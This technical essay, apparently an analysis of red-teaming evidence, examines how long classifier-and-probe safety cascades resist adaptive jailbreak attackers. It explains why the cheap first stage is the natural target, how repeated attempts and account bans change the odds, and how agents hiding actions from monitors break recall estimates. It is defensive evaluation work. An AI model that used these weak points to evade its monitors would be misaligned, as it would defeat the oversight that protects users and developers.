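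Average recall is a poor guide to how long a cascade will withstand an adaptive attacker. A cascade that catches 95% of a test set may be beaten in ten minutes, while one that catches 85% may last seven hours. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, but the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Its experts would have beaten either model within a day, so the improvement shows only in the effort required. These times are for all of a model's safeguards together, including its own refusals, and they vary with the kind of harm. Davies reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

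The effort needed to break a cascade also depends on the attacker. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme attacked one of its two-stage cascades and found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

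### The weakest-stage argument

In a serial cascade, a harmful request gets through if any stage clears it. If E₁ and E₂ are the efforts needed to find a reliable disguise against each stage alone, and the attacker can test disguises against either one, then

effort to bypass the cascade ≤ min(E₁, E₂)

In a parallel stack, a disguise has to evade both detectors at once, so the effort is at least max(E₁, E₂). In a serial cascade, evading any one stage is enough, so adding a stage can make the cascade easier to bypass but never harder, unless the new stage's filtering lets the deployer lower another threshold.

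The argument against low-compute first stages also assumes that the first stage is usually the least capable, so E₁ is probably the smaller effort, and that an attacker can search for inputs that it doesn't flag. If all the premises hold, the more compute-intensive second stage adds no protection against a determined attacker. This is the concern behind Anthropic's warning about attacks on the first stage.

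### Whether a clearance is final

In a screen-and-escalate cascade, text that the first stage clears is not escalated, but the first stage can score the exchange again as more text arrives. Anthropic's production probe does this throughout the model's reply, so an attacker has to keep the score below the threshold until the answer is complete. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that some disguised requests became detectable once the model began to respond.

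Random escalation also gives the classifier a chance to catch harmful exchanges that the probe misses. Suppose the deployer sends the classifier a random 1% of the exchanges that the probe would have dropped, and the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones it receives. An attacker who gets 100 harmful exchanges past the probe then has about a 60% chance of being detected at least once. The model may have answered most of them before the first detection, so random escalation helps only if a detection has consequences for the account.

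Designs that use the probe's score twice are harder to evade by attacking the second stage than by attacking the first. With Anthropic's weights, an attacker who lowers the classifier's logit to −5 still fails if the probe's logit is +5, because the weighted average is 2.75 − 2.25 = +0.50. A cascade that defers a middle band has a similar safeguard, since the probe flags the highest-scoring cases by itself. In both designs, an input with a low enough probe score passes without reaching the second stage, which makes the probe the natural target.

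Some pipelines limit what a stage may clear. In the computer-intrusion pipeline described in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, most attacks reach analysts through alerts that the language model isn't allowed to close. An attack visible to the model usually sets off several alerts, and the attacker doesn't write the text in all of them.

### Whether the first stage is the easiest to beat

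A less capable detector in the first stage can miss fewer harmful exchanges than a more capable one in a later stage, because the first stage can use a much lower threshold. In the worked example, the probe misses 50 harmful exchanges and the classifier, the better model, misses 95. On Anthropic's fixed set of about 7,000 red-team exchanges, a probe nearly matched a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 when both used the same false-positive budget.

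Neither comparison shows which stage fails first when an attacker searches for inputs it misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed have relevant data from testing safeguards around an open-weight chat model. On 100 plainly worded harmful requests, a probe on one of the model's middle layers blocked 89 and a guard model with 8 billion parameters blocked 98. They then ran both on 800 prompts adapted by automated searches. Of these, 100 were adapted against the probe and 700 against other safeguards or none. The guard model blocked 786 of the 800 and the probe blocked 30.

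The researchers let any safeguard block a prompt, but their counts also bound the recall of a serial cascade of the two. On the plain requests, its recall would be between 87% and 89%. On the adapted prompts, it would be at most 30 out of 800, or 4%, even though the guard model alone caught 98%, because a cascade can't catch more than its weakest stage does. The results on plain requests did not reveal this weakness.

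The probe's threshold flagged 1% of ordinary instructions, and a first stage that escalated 5% would have caught more attacks. The probe also did better on another model, where it blocked 49% of adapted prompts and 94% of plain ones. The guard model's performance depended on the kind of attack. It cut the success rate of one kind to 3%, but another kind succeeded 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

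In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, attacks succeeded 73% of the time with a probe in place and 74% with no safeguard. Defenders of probes argue that they are harder to fool than text filters because they read the model's internal states. A model has to understand a request to answer it, so a disguise that hides the meaning from the probe might hide it from the model too. The experiment did not show this effect, but it used a linear probe on a single layer, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that probes reading fewer layers missed more. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues suggest that probes could do relatively worse under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked.

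### Whether an attacker can search against it

Alotaibi and Ahmed's attacker knew each safeguard and could check candidates against it. A customer of a commercial service learns much less, because a refusal may come from the monitor or from the model's own training, and an answer doesn't show which stage missed the request. The customer also can't see escalation, so if all their requests fail, they can't easily tell whether they are getting closer to passing the first stage.

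Limited feedback slows the attacker's search but doesn't prevent it, because the attacker can recognize a useful answer. It also protects a stage only while that stage is private. A monitor that flags silently instead of refusing reveals even less, but it lets the harmful answer through.

### Disguises that make the answers worse

Disguising a request to get it past a monitor helps the attacker less if the disguise also makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested two disguises on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with the other, which is only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing.

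The loss of accuracy compounds over several steps. If a task needs five correct answers in a row and the accuracies above apply to each, the chance of getting all five falls from 22% to 2.8% with the milder disguise and 0.35% with the more damaging one. These figures overstate the protection against anyone who can check an answer and ask again.

Because the two disguises reduce an attack's usefulness by such different amounts, the researchers conclude that attackers can probably find disguises that reduce it less. Deployers therefore have to measure usefulness along with recall for each attack, and can't discount every miss by the same average amount.

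### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

If a cascade has recall R on each attempt and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one miss in n attempts is

P(at least one miss) = 1 − Rⁿ

At 95% recall, an attacker who makes 14 independent attempts has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one past the cascade. At the worked example's 85.5% recall, five attempts give a 54% chance. Even at 99%, 69 attempts are enough to reach 50%. An attacker who can retry without penalty will eventually get through, and higher recall only increases the number of attempts needed.

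Suppose the deployer closes an account at the first detection. Each new account has a 5% chance of getting a harmful request through before it is closed, so the attacker needs 1 / 0.05 = 20 accounts on average, 19 of which the deployer closes. The number of attempts is the same as before, but the attacker now loses an account with nearly every failure. If replacing an account takes 10 minutes, the 19 closures add about three hours. If identity checks raise the replacement time to two hours, the closures add 38 hours.

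An attacker who needs five answers and can collect them across accounts uses 96 accounts on average. If all five must come from one account before any detection, each account has a 0.05⁵ chance of success, or about one in 3 million. Closing detected accounts therefore protects much more when the attacker can't continue from where the last account stopped.

Few deployers could close accounts at the first flag. In the worked example, that would close 39% of benign accounts that send 1,000 exchanges, if false alarms are independent. Closing accounts at the third flag reduces that share to 1.4%. But each harmful account would then have a 1 − 0.95³ = 14% chance of getting at least one harmful exchange past the cascade before it closes, so the attacker would need only about seven accounts, on average, to succeed once. Having people confirm each flag would protect benign users better, but the attacker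 could keep trying until the reviewers reached the case.

Clymer and colleagues propose measuring the effect of bans separately, because red-teamers who keep losing their accounts spend less time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer doesn't ban red-teamers but tells them when it would have, and adds time to their score. A separate team estimates how much time to add by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods the team can't use.

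### When attempts are correlated

Independence is a poor description of one person's attempts. An identical request usually gets an identical verdict, and someone with a good disguise will do well repeatedly while others fail every time. Suppose average recall is still 95%, but the recall each attacker faces varies according to a beta distribution. The correlation between one attacker's attempts then changes the results as follows:

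| Correlation between attempts | At least one miss in 14 attempts | Chance that the next attempt is missed after one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 22% | 34% |
| 0.6 | 13% | 62% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Correlation between an attacker's attempts makes the attacker less likely to ever get through, but those who do can do it again. The average of 20 accounts is therefore misleading. At a correlation of 0.3, about 62% of attackers would still have no success after 100 attempts, compared with 0.6% if attempts were independent. Another 5% would succeed on their first account and could often keep using it, and closing accounts does little to stop attackers whose disguise already works.

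The results of repeated attacks can be highly correlated. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the same attack on an unprotected model, separate runs had a correlation of 0.62 across 100 harmful requests, largely because some requests were much easier to get answered than others. That figure is for a model's answers, but a monitor's misses can be correlated for the same reason.

The table also assumes that attackers learn nothing. If recall starts at 95% and drops by one percentage point with each attempt as the attacker improves, the chance of at least one miss in 14 attempts is 82%. A deployer who knows only the average recall can't tell whether the 51% figure, which assumes independent attempts, is too high or too low.

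### Test sets collected against something else

Red-team prompts are a better test than plain requests, but they depend on the system the red-teamers were attacking. Suppose there are 100 ways to disguise a request, and a new cascade misses 5 of them. An older monitor misses 20, only one of which also gets past the new cascade. On a test set made from the 20 disguises that beat the older monitor, the new cascade's recall is 95%. But an attacker who tries disguises on the new cascade in random order will find one that works after about 17 tries on average. If they then use only that disguise, the cascade's recall on their later requests is zero.

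Prompts collected against a single stage have the same defect. If they were aimed at the classifier, they are weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get past the probe. Apart from sampling error, recall on these prompts is still an upper limit on recall against the best attack, because an attacker could always use the same prompts.

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things a team might measure: whether the same harmful requests succeed when an attacker targets each safeguard separately, whether safeguards fail on the same prompt, and whether an attacker can beat the assembled system. None of these determines the others. Judging by separate attacks on six safeguards in parallel, 47% of requests would get past all of them. When the researchers attacked the six together, 57% did. Part of the gap may be due to chance, because if one of the six separate searches happens to fail, the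 request is counted as blocked even if it could beat every safeguard.

Researchers have repeatedly used adaptive attacks to break defences that looked robust against fixed ones, including pipelines that they attacked stage by stage. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) tests a three-layer defence for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has planted. A fixed attacker succeeded 1% of the time and an adaptive one 62%, slightly more than the 56% it achieved with no defence. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that had stopped most fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks, though the test used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable.

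An attacker may not need to adapt to a particular monitor if they can choose a type of attack that its developers didn't use for tuning. The intrusion pipeline in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* caught 113 of 128 attacks (88%) of the types that its developers had used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 (17%) of other types.

### What average recall is still good for

The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) recommends measuring detection and cumulative harm under adaptive attackers instead of on static test sets. On this view, average recall describes performance on a population of attacks that will no longer exist once attackers respond to the monitor.

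A monitor also has to catch people who don't adapt to it. Many users who ask for something harmful are careless or curious and will give up after a refusal or two. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, yet their work informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini. They present the probes as one measure to be used alongside others that act on users instead of single prompts.

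Average recall is also the right measure for unintended model errors. An AI agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake isn't looking for actions the monitor will miss, so recall measured on a representative sample of such mistakes applies. That estimate no longer applies if the agent is hiding what it does, or if its developers train it to avoid flags, because such training reinforces behaviour the monitor misses.

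Between careless users and experts are people who will make some effort, and for them the question is how much. Clymer and colleagues model novices, whom they define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. If a novice needs answers to r requests, can make Q requests a day, and has to spend E(r) days evading safeguards, the total time is

r / Q + E(r)

The model combines this with experts' estimates of how long such people would persist. Suppose persistence follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 hours. Raising the time needed to find a bypass from 10 minutes to 7 hours then cuts the share of attackers who persist long enough to find one from 98% to 50%. Once somebody publishes the bypass, everyone else needs almost no time to find it.

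Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that red-teaming can measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research. A deployer can therefore measure the effort needed to bypass a cascade more reliably than it can say how many attackers that effort will stop.

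## Red-teaming a complete cascade and reading the results

A team can find out how much effort it takes to bypass a cascade only by having people attack it. Red-teaming is expensive, and hundreds of thousands of queries may turn up only one or two serious bypasses, so the result depends heavily on how the team sets up the test and what it records.

### Attacking the pipeline that users will meet

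Red-teamers should attack the pipeline that will run in production, with its thresholds frozen. Testing each model separately won't reveal faults in the connections between them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al.) reports that infrastructure bugs created effective jailbreaks during development, and that even a perfect classifier fails if it is misconfigured. If engineers lower a threshold each time an attack succeeds, the results come from a series of different monitors, each with its own FPR, and nobody has attacked the last one for the full period.

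Few researchers have tested whole combinations of defences. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) presents what it calls the first systematic study of defences combined within and across pipeline stages. The researchers chose the preferred defences at each stage before combining them. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but it can discard a defence that is mediocre alone but useful alongside others.

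A report of the results should also describe what the attackers knew, what feedback they got, how long they worked, and what they could earn. According to CyberScoop, in 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, and access to its internal monitors. People with that much access should find bypasses faster than a customer would, so their failure to find one is stronger evidence of robustness. Rewards affect what attackers look for. A bounty that pays only for complete success gives them no reason to report a method that works on half of the questions, even though the deployer would want to know about it.

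### What counts as a success

An attack succeeds when harmful output reaches the attacker, so an unflagged request that the model refused doesn't count as a success. A failed attack can make the safeguards look more effective than they are if the model couldn't have done the task anyway. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a probe-and-classifier cascade that blocks help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that the company tested the model on tasks its older models could usually complete, so that a failure was more likely to reflect the safeguards than a lack of ability.

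An attack can succeed even if the monitor flags it, because the flag may come too late. On a benchmark of software exploitation, where nobody was trying to avoid detection, Fable 5's cascade flagged 407 of 410 runs, or 99.3%, after an average of 27 turns. A deployer would also need to know what the model had done in those turns. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their tests on recorded attacks. They graded the model's whole reply but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, so they may have underestimated how often attacks succeed.

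### Assigning each miss to a stage

When an attack succeeds, the team can work out which stage let it through only if the pipeline logged every stage's score, the thresholds in force and the text that reached the user. Suppose red-teamers get 40 harmful answers out of a screen-and-escalate cascade, and the logs sort them like this:

| What the log shows | Answers | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| The probe's score never reached the escalation threshold | 24 | First-stage miss |
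| The probe escalated the exchange and the classifier cleared it | 10 | Second-stage miss |
| The cascade flagged the exchange after harmful text had gone out | 4 | Late detection |
| No scores at all | 2 | Traffic that went around the monitor |

The team can then run the classifier on the 24 exchanges that never reached it. If it flags 18 of them, a lower first-stage threshold could have stopped up to 18 of the 40 answers. Retraining the classifier would not have helped with any of the 24, and retraining either model would not have helped with the two exchanges that neither scored. The team should also count distinct methods, because one red-teamer with a single good disguise may have produced 20 of the 24 first-stage misses.

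In a cascade that averages its scores, both stages contribute to a miss. Suppose the final threshold is zero and the cascade uses Anthropic's weights, 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. An escalated exchange with a probe logit of +1 and a classifier logit of −3 then averages 0.55 − 1.35 = −0.80, so it is not flagged. The cascade would have flagged it if the classifier's logit had been 1.78 higher or the probe's 1.45 higher. Recording both shortfalls shows which stage came closer to catching the exchange, provided the two scores have a similar spread.

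Cunningham and colleagues do not report which stage each successful attack on their two cascades got past. Their results therefore can't confirm or refute the weakest-stage argument's prediction that the first stage is the weak point.

### Anthropic's four systems

Anthropic released the paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* in January 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It describes the red-teaming of four successive systems, all meant to stop Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

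| System | How it works | Guarded model | Compute, relative to last generation | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier reads the reply together with the prompt | Claude Opus 4 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | A small language model screens exchanges for a larger one | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
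| Production system | A probe screens exchanges, and the final score averages the probe's and the classifier's | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The researchers set the thresholds of the first two systems, and of the two-stage cascade's second stage, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chats. They don't say how they chose the production system's thresholds.

The production system had an escalation rate of 5.5% and a flag rate of 0.05% in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, when it scored live traffic without acting on it. Roughly one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. The paper defines the 0.05% as a share of all queries and doesn't separate the harmful ones, although Anthropic's announcement calls it a refusal rate on harmless queries. The true FPR may therefore be lower. The shadow deployment provides no estimate of recall.

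On about 7,000 recorded exchanges, a probe's scores correlated less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The exchanges came from red-teamers whose work the researchers had never used for training. The researchers used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two detectors put the exchanges in the same order. Averaging the probe's scores with those of the classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 also let through fewer attacks than averaging that classifier's scores with a smaller classifier's.

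The researchers chose the best weights for each pair on the test set itself, which inflates every pair's measured performance, though equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier. The correlation also covers the whole ranking, whereas a cascade's misses come from the few attacks that score lowest, so two detectors can rank 7,000 attacks quite differently and still miss the same 50.

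### Thirteen discoveries against one

Participants in the bounty programmes received eight questions about weapons and looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to all of them. Language models wrote a rubric for each question, based on answers from a model without safeguards, and used it to grade the replies. A reply counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as the unguarded model's answer did. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

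| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Per 1,000 queries | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 |
| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 |

The intervals, which the paper does not give, treat discoveries as a Poisson process, the usual model for rare events that happen independently at a constant rate. For one discovery, the limits on the expected number μ are the solutions of

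1 − e^(−μ) = 0.025 and e^(−μ)(1 + μ) = 0.025

which are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing by 198 thousand queries gives the last row. The production system's discovery rate could therefore be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the last generation's measured rate.

A direct comparison of the two systems starts from their 14 discoveries in total. The production system received 198,000 of the 893,000 queries, or 22%. If both systems were equally hard to break, each discovery would have a 22% chance of being on the production system, and the chance of one or none there is

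0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

This one-sided p-value is well above the usual 0.05 threshold. If red-teamers had still made only one discovery, they would have needed to send about 293,000 queries to the production system for the p-value to fall to 0.05.

The calculation also assumes that queries are independent, but they aren't. Someone who finds a bypass does so through a long run of related queries and may then find variants of it. If the last generation's 13 vulnerabilities came from six independent discoveries, the p-value would be about 0.52.

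There is somewhat better evidence that reading the prompt and reply together helps. The three newer systems all do this, and they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries combined. Compared with 13 in 695,000, this gives a p-value of about 0.045. However, the grouping was chosen here after seeing the counts, and clustering would weaken this result too. The ranking among the three newer systems is much less certain. One more vulnerability would have doubled the production system's rate to 0.010 per thousand and moved it from best of the three to worst.

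A team would need about 1.9 million independent queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of the last generation's rate with a one-sided test at the 5% level.

Discovery times have the same problem. Participants estimated that they took 30 hours to find the production system's one vulnerability, which the paper notes is the highest minimum time for any of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery. If discovery times followed the same distribution on all four systems, the system with only one discovery would have the highest minimum 62% of the time. These times also omit the hours spent by participants who found nothing. One discovery in all 1,736 hours of red-teaming is compatible with a rate as high as about one every 310 hours.

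### Why a discovery rate is not a miss rate

The production system's rate of 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, or about one in 198,000, counts strategies that worked on at least six questions. Each strategy may have produced many missed exchanges, and the denominator includes queries that would never have drawn a harmful answer, so the rate does not measure the share of harmful queries that the system misses. Participants averaged 114 queries an hour, so many were probably small variations or quick checks.

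Suppose two cascades each receive 198,000 queries, 20,000 of which would get harmful answers if nothing intervened. Cascade A misses 20 of them, all from one strategy that works on six questions. Cascade B misses 2,000, but no strategy works on more than two questions. A's miss rate is 0.1% and B's is 10%, yet A has one high-risk vulnerability and B has none.

The researchers' test on recorded attacks gives a figure closer to a miss rate. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed (14 per thousand), which is about 2,800 times the production system's discovery rate. The two systems differ, but most of that gap exists because the two rates measure different things. If only some of the recorded attacks drew harmful answers, the probe's miss rate on those would be higher than 1.4%.

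### Differences between the campaigns

The researchers changed several things between campaigns, including the guarded model, and any of these changes could alter the discovery rate even if the monitor stayed the same. They argue that the change of model matters little because the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. But a model's own refusals also stop attacks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 may refuse requests that Sonnet 3.7 would have answered.

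For the two cascades, the organizers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with rubrics. They also stopped charging queries against a credit allowance. The better guidance should increase the number of discoveries per query, but removing the charge probably reduces it, since people can send more queries for each idea. The maximum reward rose to $35,000, but attacks that answered fewer questions earned less than before, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes.

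The flag rates differ too. The previous generation refused the most production queries and still had the most vulnerabilities, so a lower threshold can't explain the improvement since then. But the production system flagged about 40% more traffic than the two-stage cascade refused, which might partly explain its lower discovery rate.

Even the count of queries depends on the monitor. The researchers counted queries only from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were using their access for purposes other than red-teaming. This rule leaves a red-teamer out of the denominator if they evade the monitor well enough that it refuses only 4% of their queries, and a stricter monitor adds more casual users to it.

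A better comparison would randomly assign red-teamers to the old and new monitors and run both at the same time, on the same guarded model, with the same flag rate, questions and rewards.

### Grading errors

With so few discoveries, grading errors can change the result. Suppose an attack really succeeds on six questions, and the grader misses each success 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the grader recognizes all six with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%, so nearly half of such attacks would not be counted as high-risk.

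Testers often recheck apparent successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a study of two Claude models covering 7,826 harmful requests, had every apparent success independently judged again. To find successes that the grader missed, testers would need to recheck a sample of apparent failures in the same way.

A small difference between systems may also come from the grader. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) found that rewriting plain prompts as jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, though some systems showed a small or negative change. The developers calibrated their language-model graders against human judgments, but they still list grader effects as a possible explanation for those exceptions, along with real robustness and a system's failure to understand the rewritten prompts.

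Sometimes the dispute is about what counts as success. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours on a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains why the company counted none of them as a working exploit from that model alone. One involved only work that Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, Anthropic judged the individual requests permissible. Six of those produced no exploit, and four produced one with the help of a second, less capable model. Anthropic's count is therefore zero if success means getting a prohibited exchange through the cascade, and four if it means ending up with a working exploit.

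Bypasses also differ in how much damage they allow, and Anthropic notes that developers have no agreed way to describe this. Anthropic's draft framework rates a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

### Bypasses found outside the bounty

Anthropic's announcement says that no red-teamer has found a universal jailbreak of the production system. This is true if a universal jailbreak must get the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the target questions. The production system's one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to meet that definition.

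By the stricter definition, participants found four universal jailbreaks of the last-generation system, one of the exchange classifier and none of either cascade. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks of the two-stage cascade that participants had missed in 569,000 queries. Participants sent the production system about a third as many queries, so finding none there is even weaker evidence that none exist.

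In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A bounty in which people work mostly by hand won't measure how long a cascade withstands such tools.

### Later tests of Anthropic's cascades

The Fable 5 tests show how much the result depends on who attacks and what access they have. Some testers attacked Claude Opus 4.8, running with very similar safeguards, because Anthropic limited access to Fable 5.

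| Attackers | Target and conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 version; about 100,000 attempts and 1,000 hours | Two successes on single tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Private bounty | Fable 5; 2,000 submissions | No successes |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards; a few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions within hours, later some steps of longer tasks, no reliable completion of long tasks |
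| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 version; five days to adapt an earlier method | One working exploit of a Firefox vulnerability, several simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5; up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its default safeguards |

The institute's experts got answers to single questions within hours, although the public bounty recorded only two successes in 100,000 attempts. Bounty participants couldn't automate their attacks through an API. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, which the automated attacker could do and real attackers often can. The institute cautions that its results were interim and that its times don't measure relative robustness, since it was still adapting its methods to long tasks.

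Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts. The results roughly match that expectation for long tasks, which Anthropic considers the main danger, but not for single questions.

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran its automated attacker eight times per model, with up to 400 calls to the target per run, and automatically checked whether each task had actually succeeded. It judged Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information for none of 100 harmful questions and for 2 of 100 questions that had both harmful and legitimate uses. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 3% on the harmful questions.

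How the attacks are prepared can matter even more than how many there are. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a single monitor of AI agents missed 0.2% of sabotage attempts in a basic test and 23% after researchers optimized the attacks.

### Retesting after a fix

Developers normally fix the bypasses that red-teamers find. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that testers at the UK AI Security Institute broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and that they share such findings with the companies. Once developers have fixed a bypass, the attacks that revealed it become a static test set, and blocking them shows only that the fix works as intended.

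After Fable 5's launch, researchers at Amazon found another way past its safeguards. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended the model, then redeployed it with a new classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use that method. This figure is recall on one known attack and does not measure how long an expert would need to find a different method or adapt the old one. When Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards before launch, Trajectory Labs adapted an existing attack in five days.

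Measuring how much harder a fix makes the cascade to bypass requires new attackers, because the people who found the original bypass are likely to start from the method the fix was built to stop. But new attackers also have to learn the system. If they need 30 hours where the original team needed 10, the difference may come from inexperience rather than the fix. A fair comparison requires randomly assigning new attackers to either the old version or the fixed one.

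A large change to the cascade calls for a complete retest because it can alter which cases reach each stage. When government red-teamers found a universal jailbreak of an earlier set of safeguards, Anthropic changed the architecture instead of patching that one exploit. After a change like that, the team has to remeasure the flag rate, the conditional stage recalls, and the effort needed to bypass the cascade.
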